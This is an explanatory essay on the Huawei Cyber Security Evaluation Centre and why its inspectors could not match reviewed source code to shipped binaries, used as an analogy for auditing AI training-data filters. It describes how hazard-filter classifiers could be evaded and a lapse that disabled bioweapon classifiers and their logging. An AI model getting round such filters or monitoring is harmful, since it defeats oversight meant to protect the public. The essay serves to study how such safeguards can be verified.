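# The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre and what it teaches about auditing AI training data filters

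## What was the centre, and what question does it raise about AI training data?

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) was a secure facility in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers examined the products of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei for weaknesses that could endanger British networks. It opened in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre, funded it in full and employed its staff. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sponsored the engineers' security clearances and set out what assurance the government needed from them. From 2014 an Oversight Board, chaired by GCHQ's head of cyber security, supervised the arrangement. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) describes how it worked.

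The engineers read source code, the program text that people write, but British networks ran machine-readable files that Huawei had produced from such text. Anyone who approves software by inspecting its source code has to show that the files in use were built from that code, and for years the centre could not reliably do so. The Oversight Board reported the problem in 2018. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) stated that it was still "not possible to be confident" that the inspected code was the code behind the software in use. By the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the centre had verified a match for eight product builds, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that by then directed the technical work, doubted that this improvement would last.

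A similar gap could arise in artificial intelligence. Some AI developers remove hazardous documents, such as texts useful for making biological weapons, from their models' training data. An auditor could read the filtering software and approve it. But the public would be relying on the finished model, so somebody would still have to show that the developer had used the approved software to filter that model's training data.

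### From source code to binary

Take a keypad lock. The part of its program that decides whether a typed number opens the door could be a single line in the programming language C:

`int ok(int entered, int stored) { return entered == stored; }`

Anyone can read this line with a little practice. It checks whether the number typed matches the number on file. A processor cannot run the line directly, so a program called a compiler first translates it into instructions written as numbers. For the processor in an ordinary PC, the widely used compiler GCC typically produces eight bytes: 31 C0 39 F7 0F 94 C0 C3. Those bytes are the core of the binary, the version that goes onto the equipment. Turning source code into a binary is called the build, and the compiler and other programs that do this are called the toolchain.

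Suppose a dishonest programmer wants a secret way in and changes the line so that it ends `return entered == stored || entered == 7391;`. The two bars mean "or", so 7391 now opens every door. The addition is obvious in the source code, but in the binary it is only a few more bytes in a long row of them. That is why people inspect source code even though machines run binaries. The Intelligence and Security Committee, the group of British parliamentarians that oversees the intelligence agencies, wrote in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) that it is "relatively easy to identify any improper coding" in source code. But telecoms equipment runs on more than a million lines of code, and GCHQ had told the committee in 2008 that nobody could go through that much and be sure of having found everything.

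The inspector approves only the source code. If Huawei, or a rogue employee, had built the shipped binary from slightly different code, even a perfect reading of the approved code would not have revealed the change. A quick comparison of the shipped binary with one built from the approved code would not show whether the code was changed either, because honest builds of the same code can also differ. With GCC's optimiser switched off, for example, the harmless keypad line compiles to different bytes, about three times as many, that do the same job.

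A reproducible build gives inspectors a clean way to check that a shipped binary was built from the approved source code. SRLabs (2025), a security firm that reviewed the code of a project promoting the practice, describes it as a build process that gives the same output from the same source code in the same build environment. An inspector can therefore run the build independently with the approved source code and the same toolchain, then compare the result with the shipped binary byte by byte. Any difference needs an explanation. To do this, the inspector needs exact records of the code, tools and settings that went into the product.

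### Why Britain wanted to look inside Huawei's equipment

Ren Zhengfei, a former officer of the People's Liberation Army, founded Huawei in 1987, and by 2013 it was the second largest telecommunications equipment company in the world. It entered Britain's networks through BT, which was responsible for large parts of them and began a £10 billion upgrade in 2003. Officials worried about Huawei's perceived links to the Chinese state, which the company denied. In early 2008 the Security Service told the Intelligence and Security Committee that China might, in theory, exploit weaknesses in Huawei's equipment to get some access to BT's network. The government's Joint Intelligence Committee warned that such an attack "would be very difficult to detect or prevent".

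Officials considered keeping Huawei out in 2003 and at first concluded that they had no legal power to block the contract. They later acknowledged that the Telecommunications Act 1984 did give them that power. But they also feared diplomatic and trade consequences, and a compensation claim from BT that could have run to hundreds of millions of pounds. Parliamentarians accepted that by 2013 probably only Huawei and Sweden's Ericsson could supply a complete 4G system from their own equipment, and that almost any supplier would be making parts in China or buying them there. Banning one firm would have left much of the risk in place, and inspection offered a way to use the equipment despite that risk.

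The arrangement took about a decade to reach its settled form:

- **2003.** BT invited bids for the upgrade and told officials that Huawei was interested. The HCSEC Oversight Board later counted 2018 as the fifteenth year of active government management of Huawei's presence, which puts the start at about this point, in 2003 or 2004.
- **December 2005.** BT awarded Huawei a contract for some of the transmission equipment.
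- **January 2006.** Ministers heard of the security concerns for the first time, when a senior official wrote to the Home Secretary for permission to help BT monitor Huawei's work.
- **January 2007.** BT began to install the equipment across its network.
- **February 2010.** With Huawei now selling to other British operators too, the government took its concerns to the company directly and proposed a security centre.
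- **November 2010.** The centre opened.
- **June 2013.** The Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself.
- **December 2013.** The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review for the Prime Minister, recommended leaving the staff on Huawei's payroll and adding an Oversight Board.
- **Early 2014.** The Oversight Board began work.

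Huawei presented the centre as a gesture of openness. Its managing director, John Frieslaar, compared it to a glasshouse in the press release that survives as Electronic Specifier's *Huawei Opens Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in the UK*. At the ceremony on 24 November the British government's chief information officer, John Suffolk, opened the building together with a senior Huawei executive. (Suffolk later went to work for Huawei, as its global cyber security officer.)

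The Cabinet Office told the parliamentarians that the centre was meant only to reduce the risk of using Huawei equipment to roughly that of using other established manufacturers' equipment. GCHQ expected the centre to sample new hardware and software at random rather than examine everything, and to concentrate on updates, where GCHQ's specialists thought malicious code was most likely to be hidden. The focus on updates made the problem of matching source code to binaries worse, because each update brings a new binary. A match, once shown, holds for only one version of one product, and the work must be repeated for the next.

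### Corpus, filter, training run and weights

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights, which start out more or less random. During the training run, a long computation on specialised chips, a program feeds the model text as tokens, which are roughly word fragments. The model predicts each next token, and the program adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better. The body of text is called the corpus. From time to time the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. People use the last version, which has usually been through further rounds of training. The research models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens, and they were not meant to compete with the best models of that size.

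A model's knowledge of a subject comes largely from its training corpus, so developers can use a data filter, software that removes documents on hazardous subjects before training. O'Brien and colleagues built a two-step filter to keep models from learning information relevant to biological weapons. First, they used an existing language model to compile a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Any document in the corpus with fewer than two of these terms was kept without further checks, which cleared more than 91 per cent of the main corpus with little computation. The rest went to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, which estimated how likely each document was to contain unwanted material. The filter removed documents that scored above a set threshold.

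A filter's settings matter a good deal. In a stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught. This removed 9.36 per cent of documents from the text for the final phase of training, compared with 4.96 per cent for the two-step version. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes similar experiments at the AI developer Anthropic, using a classifier with an adjustable threshold. At the threshold the researchers chose, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance, with no significant loss on the harmless subjects they tested. "The filter" therefore means the code together with its word list, classifier and threshold, much as a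 build means the source code together with particular tools and settings.

Developers can also train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, or try to make it unlearn dangerous knowledge. Chen and colleagues point out that it is hard to remove knowledge completely after training without damaging the model's other abilities. Such removal is also easier to undo than filtering. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on hazardous biology, more than ten times as many as the post-training safeguards in the comparison. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user gave them.

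That resistance matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing them, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). The institute, a British government body, tested filtering on models of proteins and found it effective and selective but not necessarily durable against further training. Developers may therefore be making an irreversible decision based partly on a filter that few outsiders have seen.

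O'Brien and colleagues published their code, data and models. A commercial developer has reasons to publish less. Its corpus is expensive to assemble and valuable to competitors. A filter's word list and rejected documents could guide people to the very material it is meant to keep from them, and someone who knew the classifier and its threshold could write text that evades it. Even O'Brien and colleagues release the 24,453 documents behind their filter only on application. A developer's public account of safety filtering can be as short as the single paragraph in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That paragraph lists sexual content and personal data among the things the developer removed, but gives no figure for the amount.

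*Position* (2026) argues that the same techniques allow targeted suppression of information, so outsiders also have an interest in knowing that a filter removes no more than the developer admits.

### The question

The obvious compromise is to let a trusted inspector see the secret material in confidence, as Britain agreed with Huawei. If an auditor reads a developer's filter, tests it on samples from the corpus and approves it, the auditor is in roughly the same position as the engineers in Banbury after they had read the source code.

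| | Huawei's equipment | An AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the inspector approves | Source code | Data filter |
| What happens next, on the company's own machines | Build | Filtering of the corpus, then the training run |
| What the public relies on | Binary | Weights |

The middle row can go wrong without anyone cheating. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lapse in a different safeguard, the classifiers that block a finished model from helping to make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so none of this traffic reached review. The classifiers could have passed any audit during those eleven months.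 Somebody likewise has to run a data filter on the right files and with the right settings.

If an auditor has approved the filter, how can anyone confirm that the developer trained the model on the filtered data? At first sight, this is harder to answer than the question the centre faced. Inspectors with the right records can repeat a software build and compare the results, but repeating a large training run would cost about as much as the original, and nobody can tell from a model's billions of weights which documents it was trained on.

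## How did the inspectors get access to secret code, and who kept them independent?

The Intelligence and Security Committee first assumed that Huawei paid for the centre and GCHQ ran it, but then learned that Huawei also controlled it. The committee objected in its June 2013 report that "a self-policing arrangement is highly unlikely" to provide enough assurance about Huawei's products, or to convince others that it did.

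The committee also doubted that the centre had achieved much. In January 2013 it had 22 staff and was still working below capacity, although it had been due to be fully operational by the end of 2011. To assess a product, the engineers needed both its code and the code of the platform it ran on. Huawei began to release both only in March 2012, sixteen months after the centre opened. Operators could choose whether to use the centre, and only three of the five that bought from Huawei used it.

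GCHQ saw advantages in having the inspectors on Huawei's payroll. It thought employees could press Huawei's developers in China to write safer software, whereas outside contractors had too little influence on such a large company. Employees could also search Huawei's internal database of defects and follow the repairs, which the company almost never let outsiders do. On the conflict of interest, GCHQ pointed out that the centre's director had come from GCHQ and controlled the budget and hiring.

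None of this persuaded the committee. Better engineering would reduce accidental flaws but would not protect Britain from flaws planted deliberately. GCHQ had also compared Huawei employees with contractors, whereas the committee wanted to know why GCHQ's own staff could not do the job. The committee recommended that GCHQ employ the inspectors. If that proved impossible, GCHQ should at least audit their work, and the government should help to select them. The committee also asked the National Security Adviser to review the centre urgently.

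### Why the inspectors stayed on Huawei's payroll

The UK government agreed to the review. Its *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) added that the centre was only one part of the government's strategy and would be less effective without the rest. GCHQ had told the committee about the other parts, which included designing networks so that an intruder in Huawei's equipment could do little unnoticed.

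In December 2013 the National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, concluded that the inspectors should remain Huawei employees, mainly to preserve their access. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would make it harder to show code to anyone outside the company. Darroch also worried that taxpayers could become liable for commercial losses if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its British customers. He accepted that the arrangement appeared to create conflicts of interest, but thought it was the best way to keep "complete access" to Huawei's products, code and engineers.

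Britain was therefore giving up some independence in return for access, which made sense only if the access was complete. Darroch judged that Huawei's cooperation had become exemplary after some early problems, but at the time Huawei was sending the centre only part of the source code. It did not correct this until 2017.

The committee got part of what it wanted. Until then, GCHQ could only veto candidates for the centre's senior management posts through security vetting. Darroch gave GCHQ the lead in appointing these managers. Under an agreement with Huawei, GCHQ would chair the selection panel, but the panel's choice had to be unanimous, so Huawei could still block a candidate.

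In 2015, the HCSEC Oversight Board described the first appointment under these rules, which followed the director's retirement that year. Huawei drafted the job specification and GCHQ agreed to it. Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security, chaired the panel, which also included GCHQ's technical director. Huawei's representative was John Suffolk, the former government official who had helped to open the building in 2010. The panel chose David Pollington, a security expert from Microsoft, and Huawei ratified the appointment in Shenzhen. The government was pleased with the result but found the process too long and complicated.

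### The Oversight Board

Darroch's other main recommendation led to the creation of the Oversight Board in 2014. Martin chaired it, and Ryan Ding, an executive director of Huawei, was his deputy. Government officials held most of the seats. The members also included the head of Huawei's British business, the centre's managing director, and executives from BT and Vodafone, who advised on the industry's behalf.

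Under its terms of reference, the HCSEC Oversight Board was to work by consensus, but GCHQ had the final decision in a disagreement. Huawei's representatives agreed to every annual report from 2018 to 2021, including one in which the Board described "serious and systematic defects" in the company's engineering. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the search for agreement softened the wording.

The Board had no part in the centre's daily work, and it could not tell operators what to buy. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes, for example, an operator that had installed a Huawei system for handling text messages despite problems with its evaluation. The operator was expected to move to a version that the centre could evaluate, but a year later it had not done so.

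### Vetting, pay and premises

Everyone at the centre needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of Britain's intelligence services must hold. It typically took about six months. Until they were cleared, new recruits were on probation and could enter the building only with cleared staff present. They did not contribute directly to security reports, and senior colleagues checked all their work. Three recruits failed the vetting in the period covered by the 2018 report, and the HCSEC Oversight Board recorded another failure a year later. The centre removed all four. The Board considered the risk small because colleagues had supervised them throughout.

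These rules made it hard to find staff. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016). It made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, but one of them withdrew before starting. Some earlier recruits had resigned when they saw the vetting questionnaire. Operators remarked that the centre had to find people who had rare technical skills, could pass the vetting and were willing to work in Banbury. The centre still grew from 25 staff in 2014 to 38 at the end of 2018 and 39 a year later.

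Huawei paid the salaries, but the centre decided on roles and promotions under its own career scheme. Twice a year, the centre and Huawei exchanged information on grades, salaries and performance marks. Huawei gave the centre's managing director powers over money, hiring and purchasing through a letter of authority.

In November 2018 the staff finished moving into a larger building, which had room for working copies of several operators' networks. Government security teams judged it secure enough for the centre's work, and Huawei's headquarters separately approved it to hold all the company's source code. The engineers could do their core work only there. When the pandemic limited how many people could be inside, completed product evaluations fell from 42 in 2019 to 24 in 2020.

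Because Huawei owned the centre, American trade restrictions on the company also delayed some of the centre's testing tools and equipment. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a new subsidiary, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the American list of restricted companies. The rules on the centre's independence stayed the same.

### Choosing products, obtaining code and reporting flaws

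Each year the operators, the NCSC and the centre drew up a programme of work together, partly so that no single operator could monopolise the engineers. One of the NCSC's technical directors then approved it. The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. Most of its evaluations were product evaluations, which tested a piece of equipment on its own. A few each year were solution evaluations, which tested equipment as part of a particular operator's network.

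The centre then had to ask Huawei for the code and the hardware. A service agreement set deadlines, including 12 weeks for hardware, but the Board left the agreement out of its published terms of reference because it was commercially sensitive. The deadlines were not very strict. The audit reported in 2018 found that four hardware deliveries had missed the 12-week limit, and the centre's staff told the auditors that the limit was "aspirational". The staff allowed some extra time in their plans for late deliveries.

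Huawei continued to supply hardware and software late. In 2019 it missed the deadline for five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests, and one of the software delays held up a scheduled review until the managing director intervened. In 2020 it was late on six of nine hardware requests, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). The Board accepted this because it saw no effect on the centre's work. But the auditors had raised the same problem four years in a row, and there is no sign that Huawei was penalised for it.

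From 2012 the centre reported each flaw to the government's security specialists, the operators concerned and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. Huawei needed the details to repair the flaw, but anyone who learned of it before it was fixed could exploit it. In rare cases of national significance, the centre could therefore withhold the full details from Huawei while the operators protected their networks.

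This happened in 2019. The HCSEC Oversight Board did not identify the flaw, but it may have been one of the critical flaws the centre found that year in Huawei's fixed-access equipment, which connects homes and offices to the network. Operators had to take "extraordinary action" to contain those flaws.

Also in 2019, Huawei received three reports, all on low-impact flaws, before the NCSC or the operators had formally received them. The centre changed its software so that nobody could produce a report for Huawei until one existed for the British side.

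### What the yearly audit could and could not find

The Board commissioned a yearly audit from the accountancy firm Ernst & Young to check that Huawei was not steering the centre. The British government paid for it, and in later years the auditors held Developed Vetting clearance. Huawei had some say in the choice of firm, because the Board's chair and deputy chair both had to agree to it. The auditors also held a rehearsal before the full audit, which gave the centre a chance to correct problems.

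The audit covered six areas:

- finance and budgeting
- staffing
- procurement
- planning of the evaluation programme
- cooperation from the rest of Huawei
- reporting of results

By agreement with the Board, the auditors did not assess the engineers' competence, the quality of their tests, or who could enter the building or log into its computers. They also gave no opinion on whether Huawei should own the centre that inspected it, although that ownership had been the committee's main objection in 2013.

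Within those limits, the audits found weaknesses. GCHQ had assured the committee that no Chinese national had any influence over the inspectors' bonuses. The first audit found that Huawei's British management had been calculating the bonuses and told the centre's managers only after they had been paid. The centre's managers would review the amounts in future. In the audits reported in 2017 and 2018, the centre could not produce evidence that the NCSC had approved its programme of work. The centre's independence also depended on a letter of authority that Huawei issued to the centre's managing director. The last published audit found that this letter had expired on 20 December 2020 and that Huawei had not yet renewed it, though it later did.

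The auditors never considered these weaknesses serious enough to compromise the centre's independence as a whole. The Board's confidence in Huawei's equipment fell all the same. In 2015 and 2016 the Board had advised that the risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. By 2018 it could offer only limited assurance of this, in a year when the centre passed both of its own reviews:

| Assessment in the 2018 report | Who made it | What it asked | Result |
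| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Management audit | Ernst & Young | Could the centre operate independently of Huawei's headquarters? | No major concerns; two minor weaknesses |
| Technical competence review | NCSC | Were the engineers good enough? | Yes, and their capability had improved |
| Overall conclusion | Oversight Board | Were the risks from Huawei's equipment sufficiently mitigated? | Only limited assurance |

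These results are consistent. Independent and capable inspectors had found that Huawei's engineering was poor, and the Board saw this as evidence that the system worked.

The audits of 2015 and 2016 are more troubling. The auditors' terms of reference included checking whether Huawei gave the centre the code it needed in time, yet the auditors reported no major concerns in years when the deliveries were incomplete. An auditor can compare delivery dates with deadlines, but somebody probably has to try to build the product to notice that source code is missing. The auditor of an AI developer's data filter could likewise be independent of the developer and still receive an incomplete copy of what the developer runs.

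### The contract that limited the NCSC's choice

The clearest breach of the rules on independence came in 2020. The NCSC was supposed to decide alone which products the centre examined, but the HCSEC Oversight Board disclosed that "a contractual matter" had limited this choice in practice. The Board attributed this to uncertainty about a telecoms security bill then before Parliament. It did not explain what the contract was, who had signed it or which products were affected. The breach was not among the audit's four findings for that year.

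The Board said several times in its report that neither contracts nor negotiations should unduly constrain the NCSC. It added that "Huawei understands the Oversight Board's position" but did not say that Huawei agreed. It still concluded that the arrangements for the centre's independence had worked "robustly and effectively" during 2020.

There is too little detail to judge how much this mattered. Still, choosing what to examine is among an inspector's most important powers, because a company that can influence the choice can steer inspectors away from its worst products. GCHQ's final say on the Board evidently did not prevent the problem, and the published report gives no deadline for Huawei to resolve it.

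### Publishing findings about secret code

The Register (2015) observed that the first annual report, published in March 2015, mainly said that the centre was properly run and gave no details of the technology or threats the centre investigated. The Board published more technical detail in 2016 as an exception, to mark five years of the programme. By 2019 it was publishing even more, because it considered the detail necessary to justify its lower level of assurance and to warn operators without a seat on the Board.

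The Board did this without publishing source code or instructions for exploiting a flaw. In 2020, for example, it named a 4G base station and a broadband product whose code the centre had examined, and described the poor coding practices found there. It also reported that many circuit boards in British networks relied on an outdated operating system, and that 17 per cent of those boards had been updated or replaced by the end of 2019, but it did not name the operating system or its supplier. Readers could learn what kind of problem existed and how quickly Huawei was fixing it, without getting enough detail to mount an attack.

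None of the seven annual reports from 2015 to 2021 had a confidential annex, and the Board stated that the published text contained its full analysis and assessment. But the evidence behind that assessment stayed private. The individual evaluations went to the NCSC, the operators and Huawei, and the full audits and competence reviews were confidential. Board members could not disclose information they received without its owner's written consent. Outsiders could follow the Board's reasoning in some detail but could not check the facts it relied on.

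Those facts often embarrassed Huawei and sometimes the government, which makes them easier to believe. But the public had no right to them, because the terms of reference let the National Security Adviser decide who received each report. The published series stopped after 2021.

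## Why could the inspected source code not be matched to the software in use?

The inspectors could read Huawei's source code, but before 2019 they could not show that it had produced the binary installed on any product in a British network. At first they lacked some of the code. Once they had more of it, it became clear that Huawei could not reliably repeat its own builds. Huawei and the inspectors eventually matched one product's binary to its source code, but no British operator could install that product.

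### What a match requires

Call the binary D, the source code S, the toolchain with its settings E, and the build process B. Then D = B(S, E): run the build on this code in this environment, and the result is the binary. An inspector who has read S has learned something about D only if four conditions hold:

1. S is complete. The inspector has every piece of code that goes into the product.
2. E is known. The inspector has the same tools, in the same versions and with the same settings.
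3. B gives the same binary each time, or the inspector can explain the differences.
4. D is the binary that operators actually run.

If any one of them fails, the link is broken. For example, a doctored compiler could insert the secret code 7391 while translating the harmless keypad line, and reading S would not reveal it.

Completeness matters more than it might seem, because a single line can change the meaning of thousands of others. Programs constantly copy data from one place in memory to another. The standard C function for this, `memcpy`, copies as many bytes as the programmer requests, even if they overrun the space set aside for them, and attackers exploit such overruns. Safer versions also take the size of that space and refuse to exceed it. In the code of a Huawei 4G base station, the centre found lines such as this one, which the HCSEC Oversight Board printed in 2019:

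`#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) memcpy(dest, src, count)`

One line of the source code tells the compiler to replace every call to the safe function with a call to the ordinary, unsafe one and to discard the size limit. If an inspector had received every file except the one with that line, the code would have appeared to use the safe function throughout, while the binary used the unsafe one.

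### A match need not be exact

The third condition allows for differences because builds of the same code often differ even when nobody has tampered with them. Suppose the tool that builds the keypad program adds the build time to the end of the binary, as four bytes that count the seconds since the start of 1970. Many real tools do something similar. If Huawei builds the program at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2018 and an inspector repeats the build a minute later with the same code and tools, the two binaries will end with different timestamps.

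| Build | Program | Time of build | Sum of all twelve bytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei, 09:00 | 31 C0 39 F7 0F 94 C0 C3 | 5A 97 C1 10 | 1,545 |
| Inspector, 09:01 | 31 C0 39 F7 0F 94 C0 C3 | 5A 97 C1 4C | 1,605 |

Engineers compare long files by reducing each one to a short fingerprint. The sum in the last column is a crude fingerprint. (Real ones use a more elaborate calculation, designed so that changing any byte scrambles the whole result.) The fingerprints here differ, but they would also differ if only one of the programs contained a secret code, so a mismatch proves only that something has changed.

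The inspector therefore has to compare the bytes. The first eight match. The last four record when each build ran, and the two times are 60 seconds apart. Nothing in the first eight bytes uses the last four, so the two binaries are equivalent but not identical. The centre worked to the same standard, under which its own binary had to be equivalent to Huawei's release but, in the Board's words, "not necessarily identical". The inspector could also remove the difference by having both sides set their clocks to an agreed time before building. Fixes of this kind make a build reproducible.

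An inspector can explain one difference of twelve bytes in a minute. In a large product, differences can also come from the name of the computer, the folder that holds the code or the order in which the tools read the files. If the build compresses its output, one changed byte near the start can alter much of what follows. An inspector with thousands of unexplained differences cannot rule out a back door among them.

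### Six years of incomplete code

The centre first tried to show binary equivalence in 2011 and failed on the first condition. Huawei's developers kept their code in repositories, controlled stores that record every version. The HCSEC Oversight Board explained in 2020 that a delivery team at headquarters extracted the code for the features that British operators had bought and sent only that to the centre. A product often cannot be built from only part of its code, and if it can, the result is probably not the binary that the company sells.

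The centre also had too much code. In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board described a tool the engineers had developed to pick out the code that contributed to the final product from a "massive oversubscription of code". The size of a delivery therefore did not show whether it was complete.

The Board has not said when the centre worked out why the 2011 attempt had failed. In 2016 the Board still attributed the difficulty to the complexity of Huawei's builds, and said the centre's early work on binary equivalence "shows promise". Either the centre took years to find out that code was missing, or it knew and the Board left that out of its account.

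Also in 2016, the centre wrote a report for the NCSC on defects in Huawei's configuration management, which is how the company kept track of its code, its tools and the machines that ran its builds. British officials had been asking Huawei to do this properly since 2010, the year the centre opened. Huawei rejected the centre's findings, though in December 2016 it promised to supply full code and build environments and to deliver binary equivalence for all its products. The Board did not date the rejection, so it is unclear whether Huawei had changed its mind. Later work convinced the NCSC that the centre was right and that the defects affected all of Huawei's product lines.

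Huawei agreed with the HCSEC Oversight Board to send all the code again by December 2017, and finished three months early. According to the Board, all the new packages contained more code than before. It was harder to establish whether they contained everything, because inspectors cannot list files they have never seen. Even in 2020, the Board wrote only that full code "appears to have been provided" since 2017. The best test of completeness is to build the product and compare the result with the released binary, and the centre still could not do that for most products.

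Many findings from the evaluations before 2017 remained valid, because the engineers had never relied on source code alone. They also scanned the equipment for known weaknesses and sent it malformed messages to see if it would fail, and a flaw found this way is real no matter which code produced it. Reassuring findings were worth less, because engineers who had read a product's code and found nothing malicious could not rule out malicious code in whatever Huawei had left out.

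The public learned of the problem in the Board's third report to the UK National Security Adviser, published on 21 July 2017. By the Board's later account, that report disclosed the partial deliveries and also that Huawei's developers could not get a consistent binary when they built the same product repeatedly. The Board acknowledged in the report that these problems limited the assurance on offer. It still concluded overall, as it had in 2016, that the risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated, and it did not change that conclusion for another year.

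### The trial with four products

Once the centre had more of the source code, the obstacle was reproducing Huawei's binaries from it. The centre had been doing most of this laborious work, but in 2017 the Board shifted it to Huawei's research and development staff in China, with the centre checking their results. Nobody was sure what skills the inspectors would now need, so the centre left three new posts unfilled for the rest of the year, although Huawei had agreed to pay for them.

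After the change, Huawei's staff soon found that they could not repeat the builds either, even though they had the complete code, the original machines and the people who had written the software. The NCSC and the centre then asked the staff to analyse four products from different parts of the company, and the same failings appeared in all four.

Engineers from both sides began correcting the builds one product at a time. By July 2018, after considerable effort, they could repeatedly build one product from source code and get the version that Huawei distributed. This product was a broadband head end, the equipment at the operator's end of its customers' broadband lines. The Board hoped that the other three products would follow within the first half of 2018, along with a second batch, and that every Huawei product in Britain would have a repeatable build by the middle of 2020.

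The schedule slipped almost at once. The table compares the Board's reports of July 2018 and March 2019.

| Product | Position in the 2018 report | Position in the 2019 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadband head end | Repeatable build achieved; operators expected to install it | No British operator had been able to install it |
| 4G radio | Expected in the first half of 2018 | Centre had not finished checking it |
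| 4G core network | Expected in the first half of 2018 | Checks had only just begun at the end of 2018 |
| Optical transmission | Expected in the first half of 2018 | Checks put back to 2019 |

The head end is the most instructive case. The engineers had the source code and the tools, and they could repeat the build for one version. But that version depended on versions of other software that British networks could not provide, so it was not running anywhere in Britain. The binaries that were running there had still not been matched to the source code.

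Operators also used different versions of the same product. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators. Huawei maintained that all five belonged to one product line, but the patches separating them were so large that the engineers had to treat each operator's version as a different body of code. Matching the source code to one operator's software would therefore have given little evidence about the others'. For the same reason, the NCSC could not be confident that a flaw repaired in one build had been repaired in the next.

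### Why the builds could not be repeated

More and more unexpected files appeared as Huawei's staff worked on the four products. The centre was asked to find the underlying cause, and the HCSEC Oversight Board published the findings in 2019.

Huawei built its software on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run as programs on real ones. A team can start every build from a fresh virtual machine that contains only the tools it has specified, but many of Huawei's still held source code from earlier builds, some of it irrelevant, and other leftover material. If a build picks up a leftover file, the binary contains something missing from the official source code, and anyone who repeats the build on a clean machine will get a different result or an error.

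The toolchain was in a similar state. Huawei had installed some tools several times on the same machine, or on machines that did not need them. When a machine has two copies of a compiler, the order in which it searches its folders can determine which copy runs. Many of the tools were also long out of support. Some could produce different binaries from the same code. Others chose how to optimise a program from environment variables, which are settings of the computer and not part of the product's code. One unrecorded setting could therefore change a binary throughout, just as the optimiser changes the keypad line.

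The source code records were also flawed. Huawei's teams managed product code, the underlying platform code and other companies' code in three different ways. Some components depended on each other in a circle, so building either one required a finished copy of the other, and the origin of that copy then had to be explained. Some new releases contained older versions of a component than the releases they replaced. The worst problem for an inspector was that components with the same version number could differ significantly, so the number did not reliably identify the code.

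In one release of the 4G base station's software, the centre counted 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a free library that many products use to encrypt network traffic. These came from four different versions, and there were also 304 partial copies from 14 versions. Huawei had reduced this to six complete copies and 17 partial ones by a later release. But fragments of ten versions were still scattered through the code, and the release appeared to contain ten vulnerabilities that were already public, some since 2006. Huawei could not have fixed a new OpenSSL flaw in one place, or easily identified which products it affected.

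The NCSC saw the cause in June 2018, when the Board met at Huawei's offices in Shanghai. Huawei presented its process for managing components, with some evidence that its staff followed it. The NCSC's specialists then picked OpenSSL as a test and watched Huawei's engineers query the live development database. They found that developers were allowed to use an unmanageable number of versions, including unsupported ones with known flaws. The presentation had described how the process was supposed to work, and anyone who relied on it would have been misled.

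### Limited assurance and the advice to start again

Ciaran Martin, who chaired the HCSEC Oversight Board, wrote to the National Security Adviser about the problem in February 2018. In July the Board reduced its verdict to limited assurance. One reason it gave was that the source code could not be matched to the binaries, and it said assurance would remain limited until the work on repeatable builds was complete. Its other main concern was that Huawei's products relied on outside software whose suppliers would soon stop supporting it.

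The 2019 verdict was still limited assurance, although Huawei had made no material progress on the previous year's problems. The NCSC could give that assurance only because the centre had studied the equipment already in Britain closely enough to understand its defects fairly well. In an emergency, the NCSC could have told Huawei how to repair it. That knowledge would not carry over to new products because Huawei's teams all worked differently, and the Board warned that the risks of future equipment would be difficult to manage.

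The centre and the NCSC had also come to doubt their own approach. The Board now found it "unclear whether there is any utility" in continuing to match binaries one product at a time. Special effort had produced one repeatable build, but the centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 alone, and every new release would need the same effort again. The NCSC and the centre agreed that Huawei should redesign its build process from scratch, so that ordinary production would produce matching binaries. The NCSC advised that assurance would have to stay limited until the process had fundamentally changed.

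Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software engineering. The Board welcomed the money but called it a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified. It had reason to be wary. In September 2018 it had asked for a plan to repair a single product, the 4G base station, and Huawei had sent a document that mostly described its existing processes. The company got four more weeks and made no substantial progress. The Board added that one good build would give no confidence in the long run. It wanted to see improvement across several products and several versions of each. (By the 2020 report the centre had matched eight builds, though again through a special project.)

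### Was Britain asking for something normal?

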